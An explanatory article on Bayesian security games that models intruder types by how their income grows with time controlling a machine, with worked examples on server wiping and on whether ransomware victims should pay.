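# Attacker types in security games: hackers who gain differently from prolonged control of a machine

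## How a game represents an opponent of unknown type

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between the defender of a computer system and an attacker. It comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The model must include what each side wants, but the defender often has no idea what the attacker wants.

When a small firm finds a stranger's software on one of its servers, it may not know what the intruder wants. The intruder may plan to leave after a single payment, or may want to mine cryptocurrency or collect passwords for as long as nobody notices, in which case every extra week of control is worth money. The first signs can look alike. *Information Security Games* (Galinkin, 2021), a survey of the field, divides an attack into getting onto the target, staying there, and acting on the objective. The objective may be to steal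 data, install a coin miner or ransomware (software that encrypts files until the victim pays), or use the machine as a base for further attacks. Galinkin observes that defenders rarely know the objective, so they struggle to specify what the attacker stands to gain.

Game theorists represent an unknown attacker by giving the attacker several possible "types". A type is a characteristic of a player that the player knows and the opponent does not. In these games, a hacker's type is mainly what the hacker earns and how. In one ransomware model, for example, a victim faces either a "genuine" hacker, who returns the files once paid, or a "fake" one, who never does.

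### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good the outcome of each combination of strategies is for each player. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff against what the others are doing. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) recounts John Nash's proof that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, though the players may have to randomise to reach it.

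*Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) gives a small security example. An attacker inside a system either tries to raise their access rights or does nothing. The defender either permits or restricts such attempts without seeing what the attacker chose. If the attacker does nothing, both sides get 0. If an attempt succeeds, the attacker gains and the defender loses, and if it fails, the reverse happens.

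Suppose the attacker gains 3 from a success and loses 1 from a failure. If the defender restricts with probability y, an attempt is worth 3(1 − y) − y on average, which falls to zero when y reaches 3/4. When y is at least 3/4, the attacker does at least as well by not attacking. If there is no attack, the defender gets 0 whatever the setting and has no reason to change it, so every such y gives a Nash equilibrium in which no attack takes place. The defender can do this calculation only because it knows the attacker's payoffs.

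### Incomplete and imperfect information

A defender who does not know how much an attacker gains from controlling a machine has incomplete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished this from imperfect information. Players have incomplete information when they do not fully know the rules of the game, which include everyone's payoffs. They have imperfect information when they know the rules but have not seen all the earlier moves, including moves of chance. For example, a firm has imperfect information if it cannot tell which of its machines an intruder has entered, and incomplete information if it cannot tell what the intruder is after.

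Whether a game has incomplete or imperfect information can depend on how it is described. Galinkin gives the board game Ticket to Ride as an example of incomplete but perfect information, because every move is visible and only the opponents' goals are hidden. But those goals are dealt from a shuffled deck. If the shuffle is counted as part of the game, an unknown goal becomes an unseen chance move, and by Harsanyi's definition the information is complete but imperfect. Harsanyi deliberately redescribed games in this way to solve the general problem of incomplete information.

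### Harsanyi's construction

The difficulty he faced was a regress. What the firm should do depends on what it believes about the intruder's payoffs. The intruder's best move depends on what the intruder thinks the firm believes, the firm has to consider that too, and so on without end. A model that lists each of these layers separately is hopeless to work with. Harsanyi replaced the whole list with one probability distribution and a lottery:

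1. Chance draws a type for each player from a distribution that all the players know. This distribution is the common prior.
2. Each player learns their own type and nobody else's.
3. Knowing their own type, the players work out how likely each type of opponent is, and choose their actions.
4. The actions and the types together determine the payoffs.

Nobody is now ignorant of the rules. They have merely missed the result of a draw, and game theory already had tools for that.

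Gul uses a die roll to illustrate why the regress disappears. Someone rolls a die out of sight and tells one gambler whether the result is even, and another whether it is prime. The roll is 2. The first gambler, told "even", gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. The first gambler can also work out the 1/3 chance that the other has heard "prime", what the other would then think about the roll, and what the other would think the first gambler thinks. These layers of belief all follow from the die and the rules for who hears what, so nobody has to specify them one by one.

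The construction can also represent uncertainty about which actions an intruder is able to take. If the firm doesn't know whether an intruder can encrypt its backups, the model can include encryption among every intruder's actions and give the incapable type a very low payoff for choosing it. Harsanyi used this method to turn uncertainty about strategies into uncertainty about payoffs.

In his lecture notes, Battigalli (2023) calls the lottery a metaphor. The players knew their own types from the start, but equilibria are found as if they had not. Harsanyi also offered a more concrete reading, in which the lottery draws the players from populations of mixed types. This reading suits security well because the firm faces one intruder out of many, some of whom want quick payments and others machines to keep.

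### The parts of a Bayesian game

Games in this form are called Bayesian games, and a basic one has five parts. The right-hand column shows them for a small example in which the firm must decide whether to wipe and reinstall the server.

| Part | In the wiping game |
| --- | --- |
| Players | The firm and the intruder |
| Actions | The firm wipes the server or leaves it; the intruder exploits it or stays idle |
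| Types | The intruder is harmful or harmless; the firm has only one type |
| Payoffs | Given in the next table |
| Prior | The intruder is harmful with probability q |

A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns an action to each type a player might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the action assigned to each type of each player yields at least as high an expected payoff as any other action, given that type's beliefs and the other players' strategies (Manea, *Bayesian Games*, MIT lecture notes).

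The firm does not know whether its intruder is harmful or harmless, so it bases its decision on an average over both types. That average must include what each type would do, even though the actual intruder is only one of them.

### When to wipe the machine

Suppose that wiping the server costs the firm 2, in thousands of dollars. An intruder who exploits the server does damage of 1 before the firm can react, and a further 10 if the firm leaves the server alone. The harmful type profits from exploiting the server, while the harmless type, perhaps a bored student with no use for what is there, would only waste effort. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

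| | Harmful, exploits | Harmful, idle | Harmless, exploits | Harmless, idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm wipes | −3, 1 | −2, 0 | −3, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Firm leaves | −11, 9 | 0, 0 | −11, −1 | 0, 0 |

The harmful type of intruder earns more by exploiting the server than by staying idle, whether the firm wipes the server (1 against 0) or not (9 against 0). The harmless type does better by staying idle in both cases. Each type's best action therefore does not depend on what the firm does, so the firm can predict how each type will act.

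That leaves the firm's choice:

- Wiping yields −3q − 2(1 − q), which is −2 − q.
- Leaving yields −11q.

The two are equal when 2 + q = 11q, so q = 0.2. The firm should leave the server alone if its belief q is below 0.2 and wipe it if q is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, either action is equally good. This rule and the intruder's two fixed choices give the Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every value of q.

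In general, the firm's best choice switches at q = c/D, where c is the cost of wiping and D is the damage that wiping prevents. The intruder's initial damage of 1 doesn't affect this threshold because the firm suffers it either way. Wiping prevents only later harm, so in this model the firm has no reason to wipe if the intruder took everything in the first minute.

The example also shows how much the firm would gain from knowing the intruder's type. At q = 0.1, the firm leaves the server alone and expects to lose 1.1. If it could identify the type, it would wipe the server only when the intruder was harmful, and would expect to lose 0.3. Knowing the type is therefore worth 0.8. This value peaks at 1.6 when q = 0.2, because information is worth most when the defender is on the point of switching actions.

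### Games played in steps

In the wiping game, both sides choose without seeing what the other has done. Often, though, the defender sees something before choosing, which creates two complications.

One is that the defender should learn from it. Say the firm starts from a prior of 0.1 and then notices a large upload from the server. Suppose harmful intruders make such uploads with probability 0.6 and harmless ones with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the posterior belief, the probability of each type after the observation:

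(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

With the same costs as before, the firm's belief has crossed the threshold, so the firm should wipe the machine. If the firm had seen no upload, its belief would have fallen to about 0.05.

The other complication is the empty threat. Give the firm a third option, shutting down its entire network at a cost of 100, and let the intruder move first, either staying on the one server or probing the others. Suppose the firm plans to shut everything down if it sees any probing. An intruder who expects this stays put, whatever their type. The firm never has to carry out the plan, so the plan costs it nothing, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows it. Yet if the intruder did probe, and could still do no more than 11 of damage in all, shutting down would be absurd. Simply doing nothing would cost the firm less, whichever type it thought it was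 facing. (A defender who can bind itself to a policy in advance is in a different position, known as commitment.)

When every type is known, game theorists remove empty threats by requiring sensible play in each subgame, a part of the game that can be treated as a game of its own. This test fails when types are hidden because, as Manea points out in *14.126 Game Theory*, a later stage cannot be analysed separately until someone specifies what the players believe about each other's types at that stage.

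Perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore includes those beliefs in the solution, along with the strategies, and imposes two requirements. First, at every point where a player might have to act, the player's strategy must be the best one from there on, given what the player believes then. Second, the beliefs must follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. The first requirement eliminates the shutdown plan, and the second governs what the firm may conclude from an upload.

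The two must be consistent with each other, which makes such equilibria harder to find than the calculation above suggests. That calculation assumed the frequencies 0.6 and 0.1. In an equilibrium, they would have to result from the intruders' own best choices, and a harmful intruder who expects an upload to trigger a wipe has a reason not to upload.

Bayes' rule doesn't apply if neither type ever uploads anything, because the formula for the belief after an upload then gives 0/0. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, accepts any belief in that case. As a result, a game often has several equilibria, each based on a different assumption about what an unexpected move reveals about the opponent's type.

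### Where the prior comes from

The common prior is the strongest assumption in this model. It requires all players to form their beliefs by updating a single distribution, so "the only source of differences in beliefs is difference in information" (*Bayesian Games*, Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science).

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, notes that virtually all of game theory assumes a common prior, and gives an example of trade without one. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks the lower value has probability 2/3, a buyer thinks 1/3, and neither has any private information. The owner therefore values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3, so both are glad to trade at 3/2, even though each knows the other disagrees. Two risk-neutral traders with a common prior could never both openly expect to gain from such a trade.

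People plainly disagree about probabilities. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, Harsanyi attributed apparent differences in priors to differences in information that the model leaves out. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he recommended a common prior unless there was a special reason against it, and extended the theory to cases without a common prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have their own tastes but not their own probabilities.

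A defender may lack even a well-founded private prior. A firm that has suffered only two break-ins can't estimate from them how common each type of attacker is, and published counts include only intruders who were caught, so they probably under-represent the quiet ones. One option is to assume the worst. Huang and Zhu mention treating the attacker's gain as exactly the defender's loss when the attacker's payoffs are unknown. In the wiping game, a firm that plans for the worst wipes the server every time. If only one intruder in twenty is harmful, the firm loses 2.05 on average, compared with 0.55 if it had left the server alone.

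In the wiping game, the firm only needs to judge whether q is above or below 0.2. It also does not matter whether the intruder shares the firm's estimate, because each type of intruder acts the same way regardless. In a ransom game, however, a hacker who names a price has to judge how likely the victim thinks it is that paying will bring the files back. If the two sides start from different priors, the hacker may ask for a sum that the victim was never going to pay.

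## How a hacker's income grows with time in control

In the wiping game, the harmful intruder earned 1 if the firm wiped the server and 9 if the firm left it alone, so staying was worth 8 to that intruder. Both numbers were assumed for the example. To model a real intruder, a defender has to base the payoffs on how that type of intruder makes money.

Let v(t) be the total income a hacker has drawn from a machine after controlling it for time t. A hacker's type can then be defined by the curve v(t). Two intruders who break in through the same hole with the same tools may still belong to different types, because one's total income keeps growing while the other's levels off. If the defender evicts the intruder after time t, the intruder's payoff is v(t) minus the cost of the attack.

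### Three income curves

A hacker who mines a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin on a victim's machine uses its processor for calculations that earn new coins. The processor does the same amount of work each day, so v(t) is a straight line as long as the coin's price stays the same.

A credential thief gains fastest at the start, because the passwords stored in the browser can be stolen in the first minutes. After that, the thief has to wait for the owner to type something new, and more and more of what the owner types is a password the thief already has. The thief's total gain therefore rises steeply and then levels off. A convenient formula for the gain after time t is v(t) = M(1 − e^(−kt)), where M is the value of everything there is to steal and k sets how fast the thief collects it.

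The income of an extortionist who wants one ransom rises in a single step, from nothing to the full sum, when the victim pays. Keeping control of the machine hardly matters to this hacker once the files are encrypted, because removing the hacker does not decrypt them.

Suppose the defender evicts the intruder on either day 3 or day 10. The units below are illustrative.

| Hacker | v(t) | Evicted on day 3 | Evicted on day 10 | Gain from staying |
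| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner | 2t | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Credential thief | 50(1 − e^(−0.5t)) | 38.8 | 49.7 | 10.8 |
| Extortionist, paid on day 2 | 30 from day 2 onwards | 30 | 30 | 0 |

(The thief's gain is 10.8, not 10.9, because the two incomes are rounded.) By day 10, the thief has earned well over twice as much as the miner, but the miner gains more from the extra week. The thief earns 5.6 a day on day 3, but that rate halves roughly every day and a half. After about day 5, it is below the miner's steady 2 a day.

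The comparison depends on the dates as much as on the hackers. If the later eviction came on day 7, the thief would gain 9.6 from the delay and the miner only 8. If the earlier one came on day 1, the thief would gain 30 and the miner 18. So a defender can't label one type "patient" for every pair of dates. A defender deciding whether to reset a machine today or next week needs to know how much the intruder would gain during that week. Ranking intruders by total damage can give a different order, since the thief leads here until day 25, when the miner's total catches up.

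### The fake hacker's two incomes

Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, built a game around a hacker who profits from time in this way. The victim finds a demand for a ransom r and can discard the encrypted files, pay, or try to crack the encryption. The genuine hacker (type A1) earns only the ransom, while the fake hacker (type A2), who never returns the files, also earns from controlling the machine. Before the cost of the attack, the two types earn the following:

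| What the victim does | Genuine hacker | Fake hacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discards the files | 0 | b1 |
| Pays the ransom | r | b2 + r |
| Cracks the encryption | 0 | b1 |
| Fails to crack it and does not pay | 0 | b2 |
| Fails to crack it and then pays | r | b2 + r |

The fake hacker's income from control takes one of two values. Fang and colleagues assume that b1 is at most b2 because a hacker who controls a computer longer can mine more coins on it and steal more passwords and wallets.

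The values b1 and b2 are points on the income curve v at an early eviction date t1 and a later one t2, so b1 = v(t1) and b2 = v(t2). A victim who has given up on the files, or has recovered them unaided, can clean the machine at t1. The hacker stays until t2 if the victim has paid and is waiting for a key that never comes, or has spent days trying and failing to crack the files. Since total income does not fall, b1 cannot exceed b2. The two are equal if the curve is flat between the dates, as it would be for a thief who copied everything in the first hour. The difference Δ = b2 − b1 is the hacker's gain from staying, which is 14 for the miner and 10.8 for the thief described above.

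If an attempt to crack the files succeeds one time in ten, the miner expects 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.6 from a victim who tries it, on top of any ransom. The miner gets at least b1 = 6 whatever the victim does, so an attack that costs less than b1 is worth launching even if no victim ever pays. The genuine hacker has no such guaranteed minimum. Δ affects how large a ransom the fake hacker demands.

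The model assumes that the eviction date depends on what the victim does about the files, but in practice it may not. A victim might discard the files and keep using the infected machine, leaving the hacker in control. Another might copy the encrypted files to a spare disk, reinstall the machine the same afternoon, and only then decide whether to pay. In the second case, the fake hacker would collect b1 + r from a payment instead of b2 + r, and Δ would no longer be part of the problem.

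The model also simplifies by using a single type, A2, with one pair of numbers, for every hacker who earns from control. The miner's pair is 6 and 20 and the thief's is 38.8 and 49.7, so averaging them would not describe either hacker accurately.

### Impatience and the risk of discovery

So far a coin mined on day 10 has counted as much as one mined on day 1. A hacker may value it less, because the price could fall or the police could arrive in the meantime. With a discount rate δ, income earned at time s counts for only e^(−δs) of its face value. The value of holding the machine until time t is then

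V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−δs) v′(s) ds,

where v′(s), the slope of the income curve, is the income per day at time s.

At a discount rate of 0.1 per day, the miner's two incomes fall from 6 and 20 to 5.2 and 12.6, and the thief's fall from 38.8 and 49.7 to 34.8 and 41.6. The miner still gains slightly more from staying, 7.5 against the thief's 6.8. Discounting reduces the miner's gain more because so much of the miner's money comes late. At 0.2 per day, the thief gains more from staying, 4.3 against the miner's 4.1.

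A discount rate of 10% a day is unrealistically high for money alone, but the same formula also covers the risk that someone finds the intruder before the planned eviction. If that risk is constant at a rate h per day, the intruder is still in control at time s with probability e^(−hs), and the expected income is the integral above with h in place of δ. A risk of 0.1 per day means that an intruder with no other eviction date lasts ten days on average, which is not extreme. When discounting and the risk of discovery are both present, their rates add up to δ + h.

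The risk of discovery depends on how the intruder behaves, so it can differ between intruders and change over time for any one of them. A miner who runs the processor at full speed earns faster, but the noise of the fan can make the owner suspicious. Suppose a miner earning m per day faces a discovery rate of 0.1 + 0.025m², and only discovery ends the mining. Expected total income is then m / (0.1 + 0.025m²), which is 8 for m = 1, 10 for m = 2 and 8 again for m = 4. It peaks at m = 2, so mining faster than that lowers the expected total.

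A defender who sees only moderate activity may be dealing with an intruder who wants very much to stay, because an intruder who expects to be gone within the day has less reason to be careful.

### Income per device and time step

Intruders often hold several machines at once, so simulations need a rule for adding up what they earn. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates an attacker and a defender competing over a network of devices in discrete time steps. At each step, the attacker receives a reward r(x) for every device, where x is the device's state. The reward is zero for devices the attacker has not compromised. For the others, it depends on what the device holds and how deep the compromise goes, for example whether the attacker has user or administrator access. The simulator also deducts an amount for each action the attacker takes.

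Such an attacker's total income is the running sum of the values of the machines it controls at each step. Suppose an attacker holds four desktops worth 1 per step each and a server worth 5, for an income of 9 per step. If the defender resets the server after ten steps and the desktops after twenty, the attacker has made 5 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 130.

A device gives the same reward at every step while its state stays the same, so the simulator produces the miner's straight line by default. The reward depends only on the state, so it can fall over time, as the thief's curve requires, only if the state records what the thief has already taken. Lanier and Vorobeychik allow a device's state to include the history of its compromise, so a modeller could make a server give a smaller reward once a thief has emptied it.

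In *CyGym*, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from each device. The game is still not zero-sum, because the defender also earns from useful work done on the network, and resetting a device takes it out of service for a while and undoes some of that work. An exact match between gain and loss is convenient but hard to justify for particular types of attacker. A miner's victim loses electricity and processor time, which may cost more than the coins are worth. A stolen password might sell for very little but cost its owner their savings. So v(t) describes how much the hacker wants to stay, and the defender should estimate the damage separately.

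Lanier and Vorobeychik also make discovery depend on the attacker's behaviour. The defender first trains a detector on the network's normal traffic, and the attacker's probes and exploits are easier to detect the more they differ from that traffic. Their case study is Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that, according to US agencies, has been compromising critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021. Such an intruder earns no money from a machine, so the reward per step has to represent something vaguer that has no market price, such as the value of already having access when a crisis comes.

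### Reveton, the model for the fake type

Fang and colleagues based the fake hacker on Reveton, a family of malware that spread in the early 2010s. Reveton locked the infected computer and showed a notice, supposedly from the police, that accused the owner of viewing illegal material and demanded a fine by prepaid card. According to Fang and colleagues, all variants tended to use the victim's computer for other crimes, such as mining Bitcoin and stealing Bitcoin wallets, and the ransom was not the primary goal.

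The source for the claim is Hampton and Baig's survey *Ransomware* (2015), which records which of 22 features appeared in each of 29 variants from nine families. It only partly supports the claim. Hampton and Baig attribute the locking to all variants of Reveton, but of the five versions in their table, only three used the machine's computing power for the criminals and only two stole credentials. They suggest that the locking "may be incidental" to the theft and the mining, but they base this on what they call a brief search through the literature and cite two articles.

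One of the two is Malwarebytes' *Ransomware Puts Your System To Work Mining Bitcoins* (2013), Adam Kujawa's analysis of a new version. The program copied itself, set itself to start with the computer, restarted the machine, locked the screen, and then downloaded and ran a Bitcoin miner. Kujawa regarded the mining as a backup plan in case the owner did not pay. On this reading, the criminals seek the ransom first and fall back on income from controlling the machine, which is the reverse of the order in the ransomware game.

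The other is iTnews' *Extortionists upgrade Reveton ransomware*, from February 2015. It describes a module for stealing login details, which the criminals had added in August 2014, but does not mention mining. It mainly reports that the gang had switched to new payment cards after a vendor withdrew the one it had relied on, which suggests that the gang still cared about the ransom.

Other reports make a better case than the survey that control of a machine brings income. IC3's *Citadel Malware Continues to Deliver Reveton Ransomware in Attempts to Extort Money*, a US government alert from August 2012, warned that Citadel, the malware that delivered Reveton, kept running on the infected machine, where criminals could use it for bank and card fraud. Citing a researcher who had tracked the gangs, the journalist Brian Krebs reported in Krebs on Security (2012) that the latest versions of Reveton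 stole every password stored on the computer. The survey leaves that feature blank for the 2012 version, so it may undercount. Two years later, the security firm Avast found a version that took passwords from more than 110 applications and five cryptocurrency wallets, and had a module aimed at 17 German banks, according to SecurityWeek's *Reveton Ransomware Upgraded to Steal Passwords*.

Some evidence also supports the fake hacker's other trait, that payment achieves nothing. Threatpost (2012) reported that some victims paid and found their machines still locked, but it did not establish how many victims had their machines unlocked after paying.

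Victims paid about $400,000 a month in ransom between 2012 and 2014, an estimate that ITPro's *Suspected leader of 'prolific' Reveton ransomware group arrested and deported to US* attributes to Britain's National Crime Agency. The estimate excludes any income from mined coins and stolen passwords, so it doesn't show which source of income was larger. Malwarebytes had a chart from one of the criminals' servers, but it showed the number of machines mining, not the number of coins they produced. The values of b1 and b2 are therefore unknown even for the malware family that inspired them.

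A rough calculation shows why a gang might want both ransom and mining income. Krebs on Security published statistics from a scheme similar to Reveton. In one day, that scheme infected 2,116 computers in France, and 79 of their owners paid a total of €7,800. That is only about €3.70 per infected machine, because more than 96% of owners paid nothing. If the criminals had also made €0.10 a day by mining on every infected machine, they would have doubled their income in about 37 days.

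But Reveton's operators would have needed to keep the machines for 37 days, and locking the screen was a very poor way to do that because it alerted victims on the first day. Ordinary miners and thieves stay hidden. Hampton and Baig observe that before extortion took off, malware was profitable only if it went unnoticed and did no obvious harm.

Hampton and Baig suggest that the lock served to keep the owner out while the other activities went on. This makes some sense for mining, since the owner isn't using the processor, and for stealing stored passwords, which take moments to copy. It makes little sense for recording keystrokes, because a locked-out owner types nothing worth stealing. So the lock probably left the gang with a short-lived miner and a thief whose income curve flattened almost at once, which would mean a modest Δ.

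Unlike the ransomware in the game, Reveton also encrypted no files. According to iTnews, victims could remove it without paying, either with antivirus software or by deleting it manually. A victim who refused to pay therefore kept the files, whereas in the game a victim who refuses must crack the encryption or lose them.

These objections weaken the history more than they weaken the type. In the payoff table, a fake hacker who gets paid collects both b2 and the ransom, which fits a gang with two sources of income quite well, and the ransom need not be the minor one. The assumption that a whole malware family belongs to one type is weaker. The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence* reported in August 2026 that US prosecutors describe Reveton as the first ransomware sold as a service, which let unskilled criminals launch attacks for a fee. Two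 customers could run the same program, and only one of them might unlock machines after payment. Fang and colleagues propose estimating the share of genuine hackers from reports on ransomware families, but those reports group attacks by software, and the type depends on the person using it.

### How long intruders stay

A defender also needs realistic dates to turn an income curve into values for b1 and b2. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) searched public records for such dates. They divide an attack into protection time (how long the attacker needs to carry it out), discovery time (how long the defender then takes to notice), and reaction time (how long the defender needs to restore a safe state).

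The main source was the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 breach reports up to 2016. Hacking or malware played a part in 1,795 of them, but few of those reports gave usable times.

| Period recorded | Reports with exact values used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From compromise to discovery | 150 | Mean of 198 days; from 10 hours to 6 years |
| From compromise to the first theft of data | 5 | From 2 days to 2 months |
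| Containment | 58 | Mean of 10.5 days; at most 90 days |

Farhang and Grossklags use the time until the first theft of data as a measure of protection time, and containment time as a measure of reaction time. The database defines containment time as starting at the original compromise, so it should be longer than discovery time, but in many reports it is shorter. One breach has a discovery time of two years and a containment time of one month. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that many people had instead entered the time their organisation took to recover after finding the intruder, so they treat it as reaction time.

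The intrusions varied widely in length around the mean of 198 days. The victims discovered about a third of them within 60 days and about 72% in less than the mean, so a minority of very long stays pulls the average up. A defender can work out the average income of an intruder who earns at a steady rate from the mean alone, but the mean can mislead when a thief's total income levels off. Bringing discovery forward from day 198 to day 60 would reduce the income of the miner in the earlier example by 276 units and the thief's by practically nothing, because the thief had almost everything by day 10. Discovery limits the loss from such a thief only if it comes within days.

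The five thefts with known times suggest that the thief's curve needs a correction, though five cases are weak evidence. The first data left the victim's network between two days and two months after the break-in, so v(t) may stay at zero for a while before it climbs. In a breach from July 2013, the first theft came after 2 days and discovery after 15. In another, from April 2015, the thief took two months to get any data out, and the victim took a year to notice. A reset in the first month would have prevented the 2015 theft, but in the 2013 case a reset on day 3 would have been too late to stop the first data from leaving.

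Antivirus data point to similar delays. Farhang and Grossklags cite a study by the security company Damballa, which scanned more than 200,000 malware samples over six months. The typical gap between a sample's release and its detection or removal was 54 days, and 15% of the samples were still undetected after 180 days. However, the study didn't measure how long intruders controlled a machine. They may lose control before the malware is detected or keep it by other means afterward.

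All of these figures are about a decade old, and Farhang and Grossklags considered the data too thin for robust conclusions. A more serious problem is that the data omit undiscovered breaches, which also distorts counts of attacker types. Suppose the discovered intrusions last 198 days on average, but one intrusion in three goes unnoticed for two years. The true mean would then be about 375 days. The recorded average can also be too high, because the database also omits short intrusions that nobody noticed, such as one where the intruder copied a customer list in an afternoon, deleted the tools and left.

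The direction of the error probably depends on the attacker type. The miners missing from the records are mostly quiet ones who are still on the machine, so the records understate how long miners stay. The missing thieves include many who finished early, which raises the recorded times for thieves. Victims almost always know about extortionists, who have to announce themselves to get paid. The discovery time for extortion therefore reflects when the attacker chose to appear rather than how alert the defender was.

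The database has a field for the attacker's motive, but Farhang and Grossklags did not break their results down by it. They had only 150 exact discovery times, so some of the motive groups would have been very small. A firm that wanted separate values of t1 and t2 for miners and for thieves would have to adjust the overall figures by judgement.

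## Whether to pay a ransom when the hacker may not return the files

A ransomware victim has to decide whether to pay without knowing whether the hacker is genuine and will return the files, or fake and will not. The game of Fang and colleagues represents this uncertainty by p, the probability that the hacker is genuine.

The hacker is uncertain too, because only the victim knows what the encrypted files are worth. The victim can discard the files, pay, or try to crack the encryption. A second version of the game adds a fourth option, recovering the files from a backup. A victim who fails to crack the encryption may still pay.

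| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x | File value: what the encrypted files are worth to the victim |
| r | The ransom |
| p | The victim's probability that the hacker is genuine |
| p1 | The probability that an attempt to crack the files succeeds |
| c1 | The cost of that attempt |
| p2 | The probability that the victim pays after a failed attempt |
| c2 | The extra cost of paying only after a failed attempt |

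The hacker receives r whether the victim pays early or late, so the extra cost c2 does not go to the hacker. The fake hacker's income from control (b1 and b2) and the cost of launching the attack affect only the hacker's payoffs.

### Paying or discarding

A victim who discards the files loses x. A victim who pays a genuine hacker loses only r, and one who pays a fake hacker loses r and the files as well. The expected payoff from paying is therefore

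−r − (1 − p)x.

Paying is better than discarding when r + (1 − p)x is less than x. This simplifies to px > r, so the victim should pay only if

x > r/p.

| p | Threshold r/p | For a ransom of $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | r | $10,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.11r | $11,111 |
| 0.5 | 2r | $20,000 |

If the hacker returns the files with probability p = 0.5, victims who pay spend two ransoms on average for each set of files they recover, so paying is worthwhile only if the files are worth at least two ransoms. An error in p matters much more when p is low. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 raises this threshold by a ninth of the ransom, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from five ransoms to ten.

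The victim's payoffs leave out the harm a fake hacker does while holding the machine, even though the game is about hackers who profit from control. Suppose a fake hacker does extra damage d while the victim pays and waits for the key, and prompt cleaning would have prevented it. The threshold then rises to [r + (1 − p)d]/p. If d is also $10,000, the files have to be worth $12,222 at p = 0.9 and $30,000 at p = 0.5. The victim can avoid this increase by saving a copy of the encrypted files and cleaning the machine before paying.

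### Trying to crack the files first

Cracking can end in three ways, with these losses for the victim:

| Result of the attempt | Loss if the hacker is genuine | Loss if the hacker is fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It succeeds | c1 | c1 |
| It fails and the victim does not pay | c1 + x | c1 + x |
| It fails and the victim pays | c1 + c2 + r | c1 + c2 + r + x |

Let f = (1 − p1)p2 be the probability that the victim fails to crack the files and then pays. In the 2020 preprint by Fang and colleagues, the expected payoff from cracking amounts to

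−c1 − f[r + c2 + (1 − p)x].

Comparing this payoff with the other two options gives two more thresholds. Let ψ1 be the file value above which cracking is better than discarding, and ψ2 the value above which it is better than paying:

ψ1 = [c1 + f(r + c2)] / [1 − f(1 − p)]

ψ2 = [c1 + f(r + c2) − r] / [(1 − p)(1 − f)]

Fang and colleagues conclude that victims with very valuable files should try cracking first. In their formulas, each extra unit of file value x adds 1 − p to the expected loss from paying but only f(1 − p) to the expected loss from cracking. Since f is less than 1, cracking has the lower expected loss once x is large enough.

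With p = 0.9, p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.444, r = 0.5, c1 = 1 and c2 = 0.5, the threshold r/p is about 0.56, ψ1 is about 1.5 and ψ2 is about 15. By these formulas, the victim should discard files worth less than 0.56, pay for files worth between 0.56 and 15, and try to crack files worth more than 15.

This advice is odd because the owner of the most valuable files would rely on an attempt that fails nine times in ten, even though the hacker is honest nine times in ten.

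The reason is that the preprint's payoff leaves out the loss of the files when cracking fails and the victim does not pay, which is the x in the second row of the table above. For example, if cracking never works and the victim never pays afterwards, p1 and p2 are both zero, and the printed payoff is −c1 however valuable the files are, even though the victim has lost them.

The missing term is −(1 − p1)(1 − p2)x. With it restored, a correction that the preprint does not make, the two options in the example compare as follows:

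- Cracking yields −1.4 − 0.54x.
- Paying yields −0.5 − 0.1x.

Under the corrected formula, paying is better than cracking at every file value, because cracking has both the larger fixed loss and the larger loss per unit of file value. For files worth 100, paying loses 10.5 and cracking loses 55.4. The printed formula gives a loss of only 5.4 from cracking.

The corrected formula also gives a general condition. For very valuable files, cracking is better than paying only if

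p < p1 / (1 − f).

In the example, p would have to be below about 0.17. If the victim would never pay after a failed attempt, f is zero and the condition becomes p < p1, meaning the victim has to be more likely to break the encryption than the hacker is to be honest.

A weaker form of the published advice does hold if the victim chooses sensibly after failing to crack the files. The victim must then either discard the files or pay a total of r + c2, and should pay if the files' value x exceeds (r + c2)/p, which is about 1.1 here. Someone with files worth 15 should therefore pay after every failure, so p2 should be 1 instead of 0.444. The missing term is then zero, and trying to crack the files first becomes worthwhile above x = 140, which is 280 times the ransom, compared with 30 times under the original figures.

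An attempt can also cost much less than in this example. Security researchers publish free decryption tools for some ransomware, and a victim can try one in an afternoon. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 laboratory study in which half of such tools failed. If p1 = 0.5, c1 = 0.1 and paying late costs nothing extra, the victim does better to try the tool first and pay only if it fails, whatever the files are worth. For a new strain with no known flaw, p1 is probably close to zero.

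*Determination of ransomware payment based on Bayesian game models*, by Fang and colleagues, appeared in *Computers & Security* in 2022. The correction above applies to the formulas in the preprint. Readers can test the journal version's thresholds with the same extreme case, by setting p1 and p2 to zero and checking whether the loss still depends on x.

The correction doesn't affect the r/p rule, because the rule compares only paying and discarding. But the correction changes how many victims would pay a given demand, which affects the ransom the hacker chooses.

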